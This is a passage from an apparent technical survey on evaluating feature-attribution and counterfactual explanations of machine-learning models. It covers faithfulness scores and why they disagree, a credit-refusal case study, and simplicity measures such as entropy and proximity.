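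But their formula for the data also adds the same random disturbance to all 16 features, at different strengths. A least-squares model fitted to such data uses the 12 "uninformative" features to estimate this disturbance and subtract it, so removing them does damage the model. A retrained model can do the subtraction with the four remaining features. The test without retraining therefore correctly identified the features the original model relied on, while the test with retraining correctly identified those that contained information about the label. Retraining can also miss a feature if another one duplicates its information.

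### Training the model on masked inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject part of the case for retraining. They argue that a fall in a single trained model's output is unambiguous, because the evaluator replaced some features and this changed the output. They still object to out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike any in the model's training, because the model's behavior on them depends heavily on its random starting weights and its designers' settings, whereas people expect an importance value to reflect what the model learned from data.

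Their example is a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative. If an explanation method replaces the word with a placeholder symbol, every importance value depends on the model's output for that symbol. The model never saw the symbol while learning the task, so the training data did not determine this output.

They fix this by training the model that people will actually use on masked inputs as well as complete ones. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, with the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with words removed. Unlike ROAR, the procedure can evaluate a single explanation of a single output.

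They also compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of models with ordinary training. Filling the gaps with words from a language model often reduced accuracy by over 10 points more than the best alternative did, perhaps because a plausible new word can change the meaning of a sentence.

Hase and colleagues found that training on masked inputs changed two scores considerably. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence after removing the selected words (higher is better), and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words (lower is better). For one way of selecting words, comprehensiveness dropped by up to 24.16 points. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the new training also reversed the order of two well-known methods on sufficiency. Anchors did better than LIME with ordinary training (11.93 against 20.00) but worse after training on masked inputs (30.96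 against 27.08).

This repair changes the model, so an auditor who wants to check a system already in use can't retrain it and then apply the result to the original. The training also teaches the model to give the original label even when most of the evidence is missing, which may alter how it treats complete texts. Hase and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee removing all influence from the starting weights.

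### Hiding the shape of the mask

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that a network retrained on images with pixels removed can use the positions of the missing pixels as extra cues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much these cues reveal. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but showed it only black-and-white masks marking which pixels an attribution method had selected. It reached almost 80% accuracy with some masks, compared with 85% for complete photographs.

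They describe the problem with a formula. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after replacement, and let I stand for the amount of information that one thing carries about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right, which the evaluator wants to measure, is the information in the pixels when the mask is already known. The second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is the information the mask would add to the altered picture. If the removed pixels are all the same grey, the altered picture reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

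Suppose a model classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, so the evaluator removes it, leaving a hole in the same place. The retrained model can stay accurate by using the hole's position, which gives the good explanation a poor score.

Leakage of this kind could also explain the reversed columns in the ROAR table. If a method's mask traces the object's outline, a retrained network can use that outline whether the evaluator removes the marked pixels or keeps them. The higher accuracy counts against the method when the marked pixels are removed and for it when they are kept. Rong and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and the best when the lowest-ranked were removed first.

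Their fix, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

They compared eight attribution methods, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

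| Rankings compared | Single fixed colour | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Top first and bottom first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Top first and bottom first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, top first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, bottom first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues concluded from the last two rows that evaluators could skip retraining. Without retraining, scoring one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

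ROAD assumes that replacing a pixel with an average of its neighbours hides the removal without restoring the missing information. In a smooth area such as sky, the average may be nearly identical to the missing pixel, so the evaluator has removed very little. The high correlations show that the tests agree, but tests can agree without being valid. Agreement with retraining supports ROAD only if retraining gives the right result, and retraining tests a different network from the one being explained. Rong and colleagues themselves say that perfect agreement between the two removal orders may be undesirable, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones.

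### Measuring the fill separately

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) evaluate the method of removing features before using it to evaluate explanations. The rankings below, which use two ways of filling the gap left by removed features, show why. One copies patches from a random training picture, and the other paints over the gap with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

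| Rank | Training picture, top first | Training picture, bottom first | Diffusion, top first | Diffusion, bottom first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |

To evaluate a fill, they remove patches in random order and average the model's output for the original class over the whole curve. They regard a high average, called the R-OMS score, as a sign that the model can still handle the altered pictures. The score varied most with the choice of fill (by 0.188), followed by the number of patches (0.074), the model (0.055) and the shape of the patches (0.037).

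A model's training affects how its output changes when features are removed. Blücher and colleagues covered patches of pictures with the average colour and tested two networks with the same architecture. One soon stopped predicting the original class, but the other, which had been trained on heavily altered pictures, still predicted it confidently when most of the picture was covered. A person could not have predicted from the pictures alone which ones would be unfamiliar to a given network.

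They then propose a score that should depend less on the fill, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). Let H be the average output when the highest-ranked patches go first, L the average when the lowest-ranked go first, and R the average for random order:

SRG = L − H = (L − R) + (R − H)

With a harsh fill, R is low, so H has little room to fall below it and L has plenty of room to rise above it. With a gentle fill, the reverse is true. Adding the two differences, R − H and L − R, cancels R. Removing the lowest-ranked features first is equivalent to insertion, so SRG is insertion minus deletion with the same fill for both.

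Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing patches. Picard and colleagues later tested SRG on more attribution methods and other replacements, and found that the ranking still depended somewhat on the replacement. This may be because SRG's formula cancels a shift that affects every ranking equally, but not an effect that helps one method more than another, such as extra damage from scattered holes.

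The two groups also draw opposite conclusions when the output stays high after random removal. Blücher and colleagues call the fill reliable, while Picard and colleagues say it has failed to remove information. In the dog example, an output of 0.88 alone doesn't show whether the original grass never mattered or the new grass worked just as well.

Picard and colleagues found that the replacements that removed the most information also tended to take the image furthest from the training data. Filling the gaps with an image-generating model did not remove this conflict. They propose optimising a replacement image for each network so that the last layer before the output has zero activity, and they report a better compromise than with existing replacements. This method also assumes something, namely that zero activity in that layer means the absence of information.

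### Explanations trained for the score

If deletion and insertion scores measure faithfulness, optimising them directly should produce faithful explanations. Møller and colleagues did this with Ra-NEM, which leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to rank the pixels of the input picture. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, and replaces the others with zeros, noise or a blurred version of the picture. The second network is rewarded when the classifier still gives a high output for its original label. Since the area under the insertion curve is an average over all values of k, drawing k at random trains the network on an estimate of the insertion score.

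Møller and colleagues treat the deletion curve as the mirror image of the insertion curve, so they use one training procedure for both. This works if deletion removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. A conventional deletion score removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so the classifier receives different partial images from those used for insertion.

They evaluated the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by subtracting deletion (with zeros) from insertion (with blurring), so higher is better.

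| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. Its lead on ResNet-50 is less certain than it looks in the table, because its scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.602 over five training runs. Møller and colleagues suspect that Ra-NEM sometimes loses because it predicts a ranking from what it learned in training, while most of the other methods work directly with the classifier's output for each picture.

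In a further experiment on ConvNeXt, it mattered little whether Ra-NEM was trained with the same replacements that the evaluator used. Networks trained with only blurring, only noise or only zeros scored 0.450, 0.465 and 0.464 on the usual combination of zeros and blurring, close to the 0.468 for training on all three. The noise-only version was trained with neither of the evaluator's replacements. So the advantage carries over from one replacement to another, although every version was still trained and tested on pictures with missing pixels.

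In text, Hase and colleagues obtained high scores with a much cruder method, a random search that draws sets of words, runs the model on each, and keeps the set with the best score. On sufficiency, it beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. A search that improves a set through small changes did better still. On SNLI, it reached a sufficiency of −1.65, meaning the model was more confident when given only the selected words than when given the complete input. The same search on models trained with masked inputs gave 14.16. The researchers think out-of-distribution inputs make high scores easier to reach, because a search can more easily find subsets that push the model's confidence to an extreme. They see no objection to optimising the score for models trained on masked inputs.

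A high score from such a method proves that the selected features, with the rest replaced, are enough to keep the output high, or that removing them lowers it. It also shows that, by the same criterion, a better ranking existed than the ones competing methods found. It does not show that the model relied on those features in the complete input, and the score is a weaker check once it has become the training target (Goodhart's law). Møller and colleagues make their claim conditional on accepting these curves as a measure of faithfulness. They also report that Ra-NEM needs to remove fewer pixels than two other methods before the label changes, but this is another removal test that replaces pixels with zeros. In a more independent check, they randomised the network's weights and the rankings changed almost completely. The rankings therefore depend on the classifier, though they could still misrepresent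 it.

In the dog example, a method trained to lower a deletion score computed with grey patches would learn to rank the grass near the top, because covering the grass reduces the output by 0.40. The method's score would improve, even though a realistic replacement for the grass changes the output by only 0.02.

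## Why scores for the same property disagree

Faithfulness scores could rank the same explanations in opposite orders even if researchers found a replacement value that removed information cleanly and never produced an out-of-distribution input. One score may test whether the model needs the features in a rationale, while another tests whether those features alone are enough, and a feature can pass one test and fail the other.

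### Features that are enough and features that are needed

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two scores that Hase and colleagues used for rationales, test these things separately. Let W be the set of features that a rationale selects, and S the model's output for the original label:

sufficiency = S(x) − S(x with only W kept), where lower is better

comprehensiveness = S(x) − S(x with W removed), where higher is better

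In an invented example, a review reads "Superb, hardly flawed". Given the full text, a classifier outputs a 0.9 probability that the review is favourable. The features are the words "superb" (A), "hardly" (B) and "flawed" (C). One rationale selects A and another selects C.

| Rationale | Output with only this word | Output without this word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
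| A, "superb" | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0** | 0.1 |
| C, "flawed" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | **0.5** |

A scores better on sufficiency, and C scores better on comprehensiveness. A does badly on comprehensiveness because "hardly flawed" carries nearly the same message as "superb", so removing "superb" barely lowers the output. C does well because removing "flawed" leaves "Superb, hardly", which the classifier treats much like "hardly superb".

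The two scores can only conflict when features interact. If every word added a fixed amount to the output whatever the other words were, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would add up to the same total for every rationale, and the rationale with the lower sufficiency would always have the higher comprehensiveness. In general,

sufficiency + comprehensiveness = S(x) − S(blank) + J

J = S(x) − S(only W) − S(without W) + S(blank)

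J is negative when W and the rest of the input duplicate each other, and positive when each has its effect only when the other is present. If a blank text gets 0.5, J is −0.3 for "superb" and 0.7 for "flawed". In the extreme case of duplication, two words are each enough to produce the full output, so either word alone has perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness. An evaluator who used only comprehensiveness would conclude that neither word mattered.

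Infidelity is a score for attributions. It treats the attribution values Rᵢ as a prediction of how far the output will fall when the input changes, and measures the error. If d lists the amounts subtracted from the features,

infidelity = average over d of ( Σ Rᵢdᵢ − [S(x) − S(x − d)] )²

Lower infidelity is better. The evaluator chooses which changes d to average over, and this choice can put either word first. Suppose the classifier also returns 0.6 for "Superb, flawed" and 0.3 for "hardly". If the evaluator removes one word at a time, the output falls by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so an attribution with those values has zero infidelity and C comes first, as it does on comprehensiveness. If the evaluator removes two words at a time, the only attribution with zero infidelity assigns 0.6 to "superb" and 0 to the others, so A comes first, as it does on sufficiency.

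In this example, "hardly" lowers the output in some contexts. Shanklin and colleagues show that the conflict doesn't depend on such features by constructing a four-feature model in which adding a feature never lowers the output. The model outputs 20 for the complete input. The evaluator uses the two highest-ranked features of each attribution as the rationale, and computes infidelity by removing one feature at a time and averaging the results.

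| Attribution values | Rationale | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution is the best of the three on a different score. Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 12 of the 20 points, yet features 1 and 2 by themselves produce an output of only 1. No other attribution could be best on all three scores either, because only the values 12, 3, 2 and 1 give zero infidelity. This is a problem for proposals such as *DeepFaith* (2025), which combines widely used faithfulness scores in one framework and derives a single training objective to replace the missing correct explanation. For a model like this one, any such objective has to trade one score against another.

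### Disagreement on trained models

Constructed examples show that scores can conflict, but not how often they do. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. They compare the network to a person taking several tests, each attribution method to one of the tests, and each picture to a rater who marks them. The scores are unreliable if the ranking of the methods changes from picture to picture.

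They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and tested four attribution methods, plus an edge filter that ignores the network, on all 10,000 test pictures. They computed a deletion score, the average fall in output over the first 100 pixels removed, once with the highest-ranked pixels first and once with the lowest-ranked first. For a single-pixel score, they removed one pixel at a time and correlated the attributions with the falls in output. For each score, they replaced the removed pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

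To measure agreement between pictures, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every picture and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, partly because the edge filter's rank was more consistent across pictures than the ranks of the real methods. Without the edge filter, the highest value was 0.37, and alpha for the single-pixel score stayed below 0.1.

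Averages over 10,000 pictures have small margins of error, so a published ranking can look reliable and still be a poor guide to which heat map to trust for the next picture. But a low alpha, which means that the ranking varies from picture to picture, does not prove that the score is wrong. Raters who mark the same exam should agree, whereas one attribution method may really be better for frogs and another for ships.

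Tomsett and colleagues then correlated the scores with one another across all the pictures, separately for each attribution method. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations among the five methods, counting the edge filter.

| Scores compared | Lowest | Highest | Sign if the scores agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, average colour and random colours | 0.57 | 0.77 | + |
| Deletion and single-pixel | 0.00 | 0.34 | + |
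| Deletion, top first and bottom first | 0.11 | 0.77 | − |
| Deletion, bottom first, and single-pixel | −0.22 | −0.09 | − |

In the third row, scores that agreed would have a negative correlation, because a smaller fall is better when the evaluator removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. The values are positive, so a method tends to score well with one removal order on the same pictures where it scores badly with the other. This is probably because the network's output falls easily on some pictures, whichever pixels the evaluator removes. By the same logic, the negative values in the last row show weak agreement, although Tomsett and colleagues present them as further evidence of inconsistency.

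Reversing the removal order also reversed the ranking of methods. SHAP and gradient × input did best when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, while the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best when the lowest-ranked were removed first. Part of the reason is that SHAP and gradient × input give negative values to pixels that count against the label, so removing the lowest-ranked pixels first meant starting with the most negative. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the pictures, so removing evidence against the label could hardly raise its output. On the 1,600 pictures with a confidence of 80% or less, the methods with negative values did better than random. "Least important" can mean having no effect or having the most negative effect, and the formula used the second meaning. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network and describe their results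 as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general finding.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) compared three scores on five tabular datasets, using a linear model and a small neural network for each dataset. They tested three attribution methods, each with four different replacement values, and included random attributions as a control. The ablation score changes features in order of importance and measures how much worse the model performs. PGI ("prediction gap on important features") adds noise to the top k features and averages the absolute change in output. The bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one method's explanations with those of the other methods, and the method closest to the rest scores best.

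The rankings showed little consensus. Barr and colleagues also tested the scores on a linear model whose correct attributions were known. They shuffled a growing share of the attributions so that these no longer matched their inputs. Only the ablation score worsened steadily as the share grew. The bottleneck distance could not separate the sets with up to half of the attributions shuffled, and PGI rose and fell.

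These failures have different causes. PGI depends on k, for which Barr and colleagues find no theoretical basis. In one example from a spam dataset, the replacement value that ranked first changed at k = 12 and again after k = 41. With one kind of noise, random attributions scored better than real ones. The bottleneck distance doesn't test faithfulness, since it favors explanations that resemble others. Barr and colleagues point out that if most of the candidates are poor, the top-ranked one will probably be poor too. Disagreement between the bottleneck distance and the ablation score is therefore little evidence of whether tests of faithfulness conflict.

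*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared five scores on image classifiers and on language models that classify film reviews. Two were infidelity and a deletion score. The third, the "gap" score, is the difference between the deletion curves for the two removal orders. The consensus score measures similarity to the average explanation of several models. The patch score uses pictures with a painted patch that determines the label, and checks whether the attribution highlights that patch. The table gives the correlations with the sign of infidelity reversed, so that positive values always mean agreement.

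| | Gap | Consensus | Infidelity | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Gap | | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Consensus | | | 0.59 | −0.08 |
| Infidelity | | | | −0.17 |

The deletion score is one of the two parts of the gap score, yet the two scores correlate at only 0.29. The highest correlation, between infidelity and consensus, is hard to interpret because a perfectly faithful explanation would still get a poor consensus score if its network worked differently from the others. Li and colleagues calculated the correlations across all combinations of model and method, so some may reflect differences between models. On ResNet-50 alone, Grad-CAM was best on three scores, Integrated Gradients on deletion and SmoothGrad on infidelity. All three beat random attributions on every score, although Grad-CAM did so only narrowly on deletion (0.628 against 0.599). The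 scores could therefore identify useless explanations, but they differed on which method was best. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* extends such comparisons to 17 methods, 20 scores and 7,560 combinations, and warns that conflicting scores can make rankings unreliable.

More recent results show more agreement. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on models that process documents such as forms and receipts. It used four models, eight datasets and 17 scores, 11 of which were meant to measure faithfulness or closely related qualities. It ranked the methods by each score and correlated the rankings. Sufficiency, two scores based on deletion curves, and two that correlate attributions with falls in output all agreed strongly with one another. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with the other faithfulness scores, at about 0.5 to 0.65.

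Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the other scores. Monotonicity is 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction as the evaluator changes features in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. Slight noise in the curve is enough to produce a 0, so most explanations got 0. Infidelity was almost the same for every method except the two based on attention. A score that barely varies can't agree with other scores, but it doesn't give a competing ranking either. Saifullah and colleagues considered both scores unsuitable for their setting.

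Infidelity was informative in M4, so the problem may be how each group implemented it. In DocXEval, infidelity added noise directly to the inputs, while the scores that agreed removed whole words or image patches and used the same replacement values. Those shared choices may also explain part of the agreement, since a poor replacement value would distort all of these scores in similar ways. The correlations use rankings averaged over whole datasets, so sufficiency and a deletion score can still conflict on a single document, as they can on the review.

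### Concepts, specifications and errors

Shanklin and colleagues explain where these conflicts come from by dividing a score into comparisons, an assessment and an aggregation. Each comparison pairs the original input with a changed one, and the assessment determines which model response counts in the explanation's favour. They rewrote eight published scores in this form without changing how any score ranks explanations. Five are listed here, adjusted so that higher is better.

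| Score | Changed input | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Fall in output | None, one comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Minus the fall in output | None, one comparison |
| Average fall in a deletion curve | Top features removed, in growing sets | Fall in output | Average |
| PGI | Noise added to top features | Absolute change in output | Average |
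| Infidelity | Random changes | Minus the squared prediction error | Average |

Small differences in how scores are defined can make them disagree. If changing the top feature raises the output by 0.3, the increase counts for the explanation under PGI and against it under a deletion score.

Shanklin and colleagues give three reasons why two scores may disagree. First, their designers may hold competing concepts of faithfulness. For example, one may require an explanation to match the model's internal computation, while the other only requires the output to fall when the features named in the explanation are removed. Second, the designers may share a concept but specify it differently, so that the scores test different claims about the model. Third, they may agree on both the concept and its specification, but the scores may differ because of measurement error, as when two evaluators estimate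 the same average from different samples.

They argue that specification best explains why the eight scores differ. All eight judge an explanation by the model's outputs, so the underlying concept appears to be the same. Each rewritten score also reproduces the original's ranking exactly, so the differences come from what the formulas define, not how well they are calculated. Their other argument, which doesn't rely on the eight formulas, is that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and we can only judge the accuracy of a definite claim. A rationale that marks "superb" might mean that the word is enough for the output or that the output depends on it. An attribution might be meant to predict changes in the output, or only to rank features correctly. The form of an explanation doesn't determine which claim is being made, so the evaluator has to infer it from how the explanation is used.

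The review supports them. The classifier's outputs are exact, so more data would not make sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree about "superb" and "flawed". The two scores disagree because they measure different things, and both are correct.

The argument against measurement error is weaker. Two formulas can define different quantities and still have the same target, just as a mercury thermometer records the length of a column and an electronic one records resistance, but both measure temperature. A better test is whether a user could want one answer without the other. Someone may well want to know whether a word was enough without caring whether it was needed. It's hard to imagine a user who wants to know how the network responds to random colours in particular, so when a deletion score changes with the colour of the fill, measurement error is the more natural explanation. Shanklin and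 colleagues allow for this, saying that the choice of replacement could lead to either measurement error or a difference in target.

Their case against rival concepts follows partly from their own rules. To fit their form, a score must use the model only through its outputs for the original and changed inputs. This rule excludes scores based on the network's internal computation, so the remaining scores were bound to share a standard. The consensus score in M4 and the bottleneck distance don't fit the form either, because both compare explanations with other explanations. Some of the measured disagreement involves scores like these, which arguably concern a different concept.

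The evidence above does not establish that specification explains most of the disagreement on real models, because Shanklin and colleagues analysed only formulas and one constructed model, and none of the experiments separates the three causes. DocXEval's monotonicity score looks like a failed instrument. The reversal that Tomsett and colleagues found has several causes, including an unsettled meaning of "least important" and a fill that left edges visible.

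The paper limits its analysis to attributions and rationales for single outputs of a fixed model, and excludes ROAR and other tests that retrain the model. It suggests that a similar analysis may extend to counterfactual explanations, but doesn't attempt one. It also doesn't cover explanations written in words, whose scores conflict too. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness tests gave opposite verdicts on 48% of the explanations for one question-answering dataset, averaged over four language models (range 36% to 54%). Two coin tosses would differ half the time, but a fair comparison with chance would need to account for how often explanations pass each test.

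What an evaluator should do about a conflict depends on its cause. A better fill or more samples can address measurement error. If the scores specify the property differently, the evaluator has to decide what the user needs to know, and averaging the scores only hides that decision. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes choosing between conflicting scores by their diagnosticity, the probability that a score ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Diagnosticity can expose a broken score when one of the two explanations is random, because almost any specification would rank the random one lower. But evaluators can't use it to choose between "superb" and "flawed" until someone has decided what "more faithful" means in that case.

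### Reasons for refusing a loan

The credit-refusal notices in Shanklin and colleagues' case study show how an explanation's use can narrow the choice of score. According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the law, the "principal reasons" in a notice must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In effect, this requires faithfulness. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the interpretation does not require any one method for choosing the reasons.

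Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method for models that predict the risk of default. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. Starting from the reference, it switches the factors to the applicant's values one by one and records the change in the model's output at each step. It then averages each factor's changes over every possible order. This divides the whole difference in output between the two profiles among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

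In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, the output is the log-odds of default, so higher values count against the applicant. A short credit history and high utilization (the share of available credit in use) together add 4, which multiplies the odds of default by about 55, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

When the method switches credit history before utilization, history adds 0 and utilization adds 4. In the opposite order, utilization adds 0 and history adds 4. Each gets an average share of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries instead. But correcting either history or utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Suppose the applicant's log-odds are 3.5 above the limit for approval and the utilization figure is a clerical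 error. Correcting it would be enough for approval, but the notice doesn't list utilization, so the applicant has no reason to check it.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict here, as they did for the review. The scores below are in log-odds, and "removing" a factor means setting it to its reference value.

| Factors named in the notice | Sum of shares | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
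|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | **5.5** | **4** | 5.5 |
| Late payments, utilization | 5 | 6.5 | **7** |
| History, utilization | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |

Sufficiency and the bank's method favour the first notice, while comprehensiveness favours the second. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would produce the third, because history and utilization each have an effect of 4. That notice would help an applicant who can fix only one factor, but it would be the least useful of the three to an applicant who can fix two, because correcting both history and utilization removes the same 4 points as correcting one.

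The legal setting gives some guidance on the reference profile. The notice explains why the lender refused the application, which favours a comparison with the standard for approval. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The notices are also meant to show applicants where they fell short, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the passing score. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor. The choice can change the reasons given. If the applicant and a typical barely approved person both have three recent inquiries, and the 75th-percentile profile has none, inquiries could appear as a principal reason only when the applicant is compared with the 75th-percentile profile.

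This supports using a close reference but does not make one a legal requirement. The official interpretation's other example method compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, which may not be near the limit.

The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice, which is a good reason for the bank's method if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference. The rules don't require that reading, and the notice doesn't report the shares. In this example, the aim of helping applicants find errors and improve their applications is a reason against that reading. The notices are also meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. If one of the two interacting factors closely tracked a protected characteristic, dividing the effect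 could keep that factor off the notice.

Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone doesn't work in every case. Suppose instead that the model adds 4 points if the applicant has a short history, high utilization, or both. For an applicant with both, correcting only one changes nothing, so each factor gets a score of zero, although together they account for 4 points. This is redundancy again, and the bank's method handles it better because it gives each factor a share of 2. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule for both cases. They also hold the number of reasons fixed and leave the justification of the assessment and the aggregation to future work.

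## Scores for simplicity, stability and agreement with human answers

A lender could send a rejected applicant a notice listing all forty factors in its model with their exact shares. The notice might be faithful to the model, but few applicants would read it to the end. Researchers therefore also score explanations for simplicity, for stability when the input changes slightly, and for agreement with answers that people give. Evaluators can compute many of these scores with little computation because they don't need to run the model, but a score based on the explanation alone can't show whether the explanation is right about the model.

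### Counting features and measuring their spread

The most basic simplicity score is a count. Nauta and colleagues list papers that count the features in an explanation or the rules in a set, or that average the number of steps in a path through a decision tree. These scores rest on the assumption that people can take in only a limited amount of information at once, so a shorter explanation is easier to understand.

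Counting works for a rationale, but an attribution may give nearly every feature some small value. The evaluator can count only the features whose share of the total exceeds a threshold. Alternatively, the evaluator can measure how widely the importance is spread, as Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed. Each feature's share is

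Pᵢ = |Rᵢ| / (|R₁| + … + |R_N|)

and the score is the entropy of the shares:

complexity = − Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

A lower complexity score means a simpler explanation. The score is an entropy, so it is 0 if one feature has all the importance and ln N if all N features have equal shares. Counts and entropy can disagree, as two invented attributions show.

| | One feature at 90%, ten at 1% each | Two features at 50% each | Simpler |
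|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.56 | 0.69 | Eleven features |
| Features above 5% | 1 | 2 | Eleven features |
| Features above 0.5% | 11 | 2 | Two features |

Someone who reads only the top line may agree with the entropy score, while someone who has to read the whole list probably won't.

Evaluators must also choose how to compare inputs of different lengths. Saifullah and colleagues normalise the entropy to make documents with different numbers of features comparable. If the evaluator does this by dividing by the maximum, ln N, an explanation that splits the importance equally between two words of a four-word text gets 0.50, while one that splits it equally among three words of a twenty-word text gets 0.37. The second explanation therefore counts as simpler, although it uses more words. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) instead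 scores only the top of each list. It takes the list's length from the number of explanations that another method produced for the same text, so one method's score depends partly on another's output.

Entropy also ignores how the features are arranged. A heat map that equally marks 400 adjoining pixels covering a dog has a complexity of 5.99. One that equally marks 40 scattered pixels has a complexity of 3.69, although most people would find the first map easier to understand.

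A better simplicity score does not indicate a more useful explanation when the model is complicated. If a model gives forty features equal weight, an attribution that also weights them equally gets the worst possible complexity score, while one that assigns everything to an arbitrary feature gets a perfect 0. Bhatt and colleagues accept that a complex explanation may be faithful, and treat faithfulness as a separate requirement. They also show that combining explanations can produce a more complex one. The attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a complexity of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum for two features, ln 2.

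### Small changes in counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is simple if it changes little. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, computed seven common scores, two of which measure the amount of change. With x for the original input and x′ for the changed one,

sparsity = the number of features for which x′ᵢ differs from xᵢ

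proximity = ( Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Lower is better for both, on the assumption that people find a few small changes easier to understand and act on. Liedeker and colleagues set p to 1, which makes proximity the plain sum of the changes.

Proximity adds up changes in dollars, years and numbers of credit cards, so the evaluator must first put the columns on a common scale. Liedeker and colleagues rescaled every numerical column to run from −1 to 1. Suppose a lender would approve an applicant if they earned $10,000 more or closed one credit card. In the data, people have 0 to 8 cards, and the lowest income is $10,000.

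| Highest income in the data | Distance for $10,000 more | Distance for one card fewer | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110,000 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Higher income |
| $60,000 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Fewer cards |

One rich customer in the data can therefore change which counterfactual is nearest, even if the model and the applicant stay the same. Categories raise a similar problem. Evaluators often turn a category such as colour into one column per colour, with a one for the colour that applies and zeros elsewhere. Changing the colour then alters two columns by 1 each, a distance of 2, which is as far as moving a rescaled numerical column from its minimum to its maximum.

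The value of p can also change which counterfactual is nearer. A counterfactual with one change of 0.5 is nearer than one with three changes of 0.2 each if p is 1 (distances of 0.5 and 0.6), but farther if p is 2 (0.5 and 0.35).

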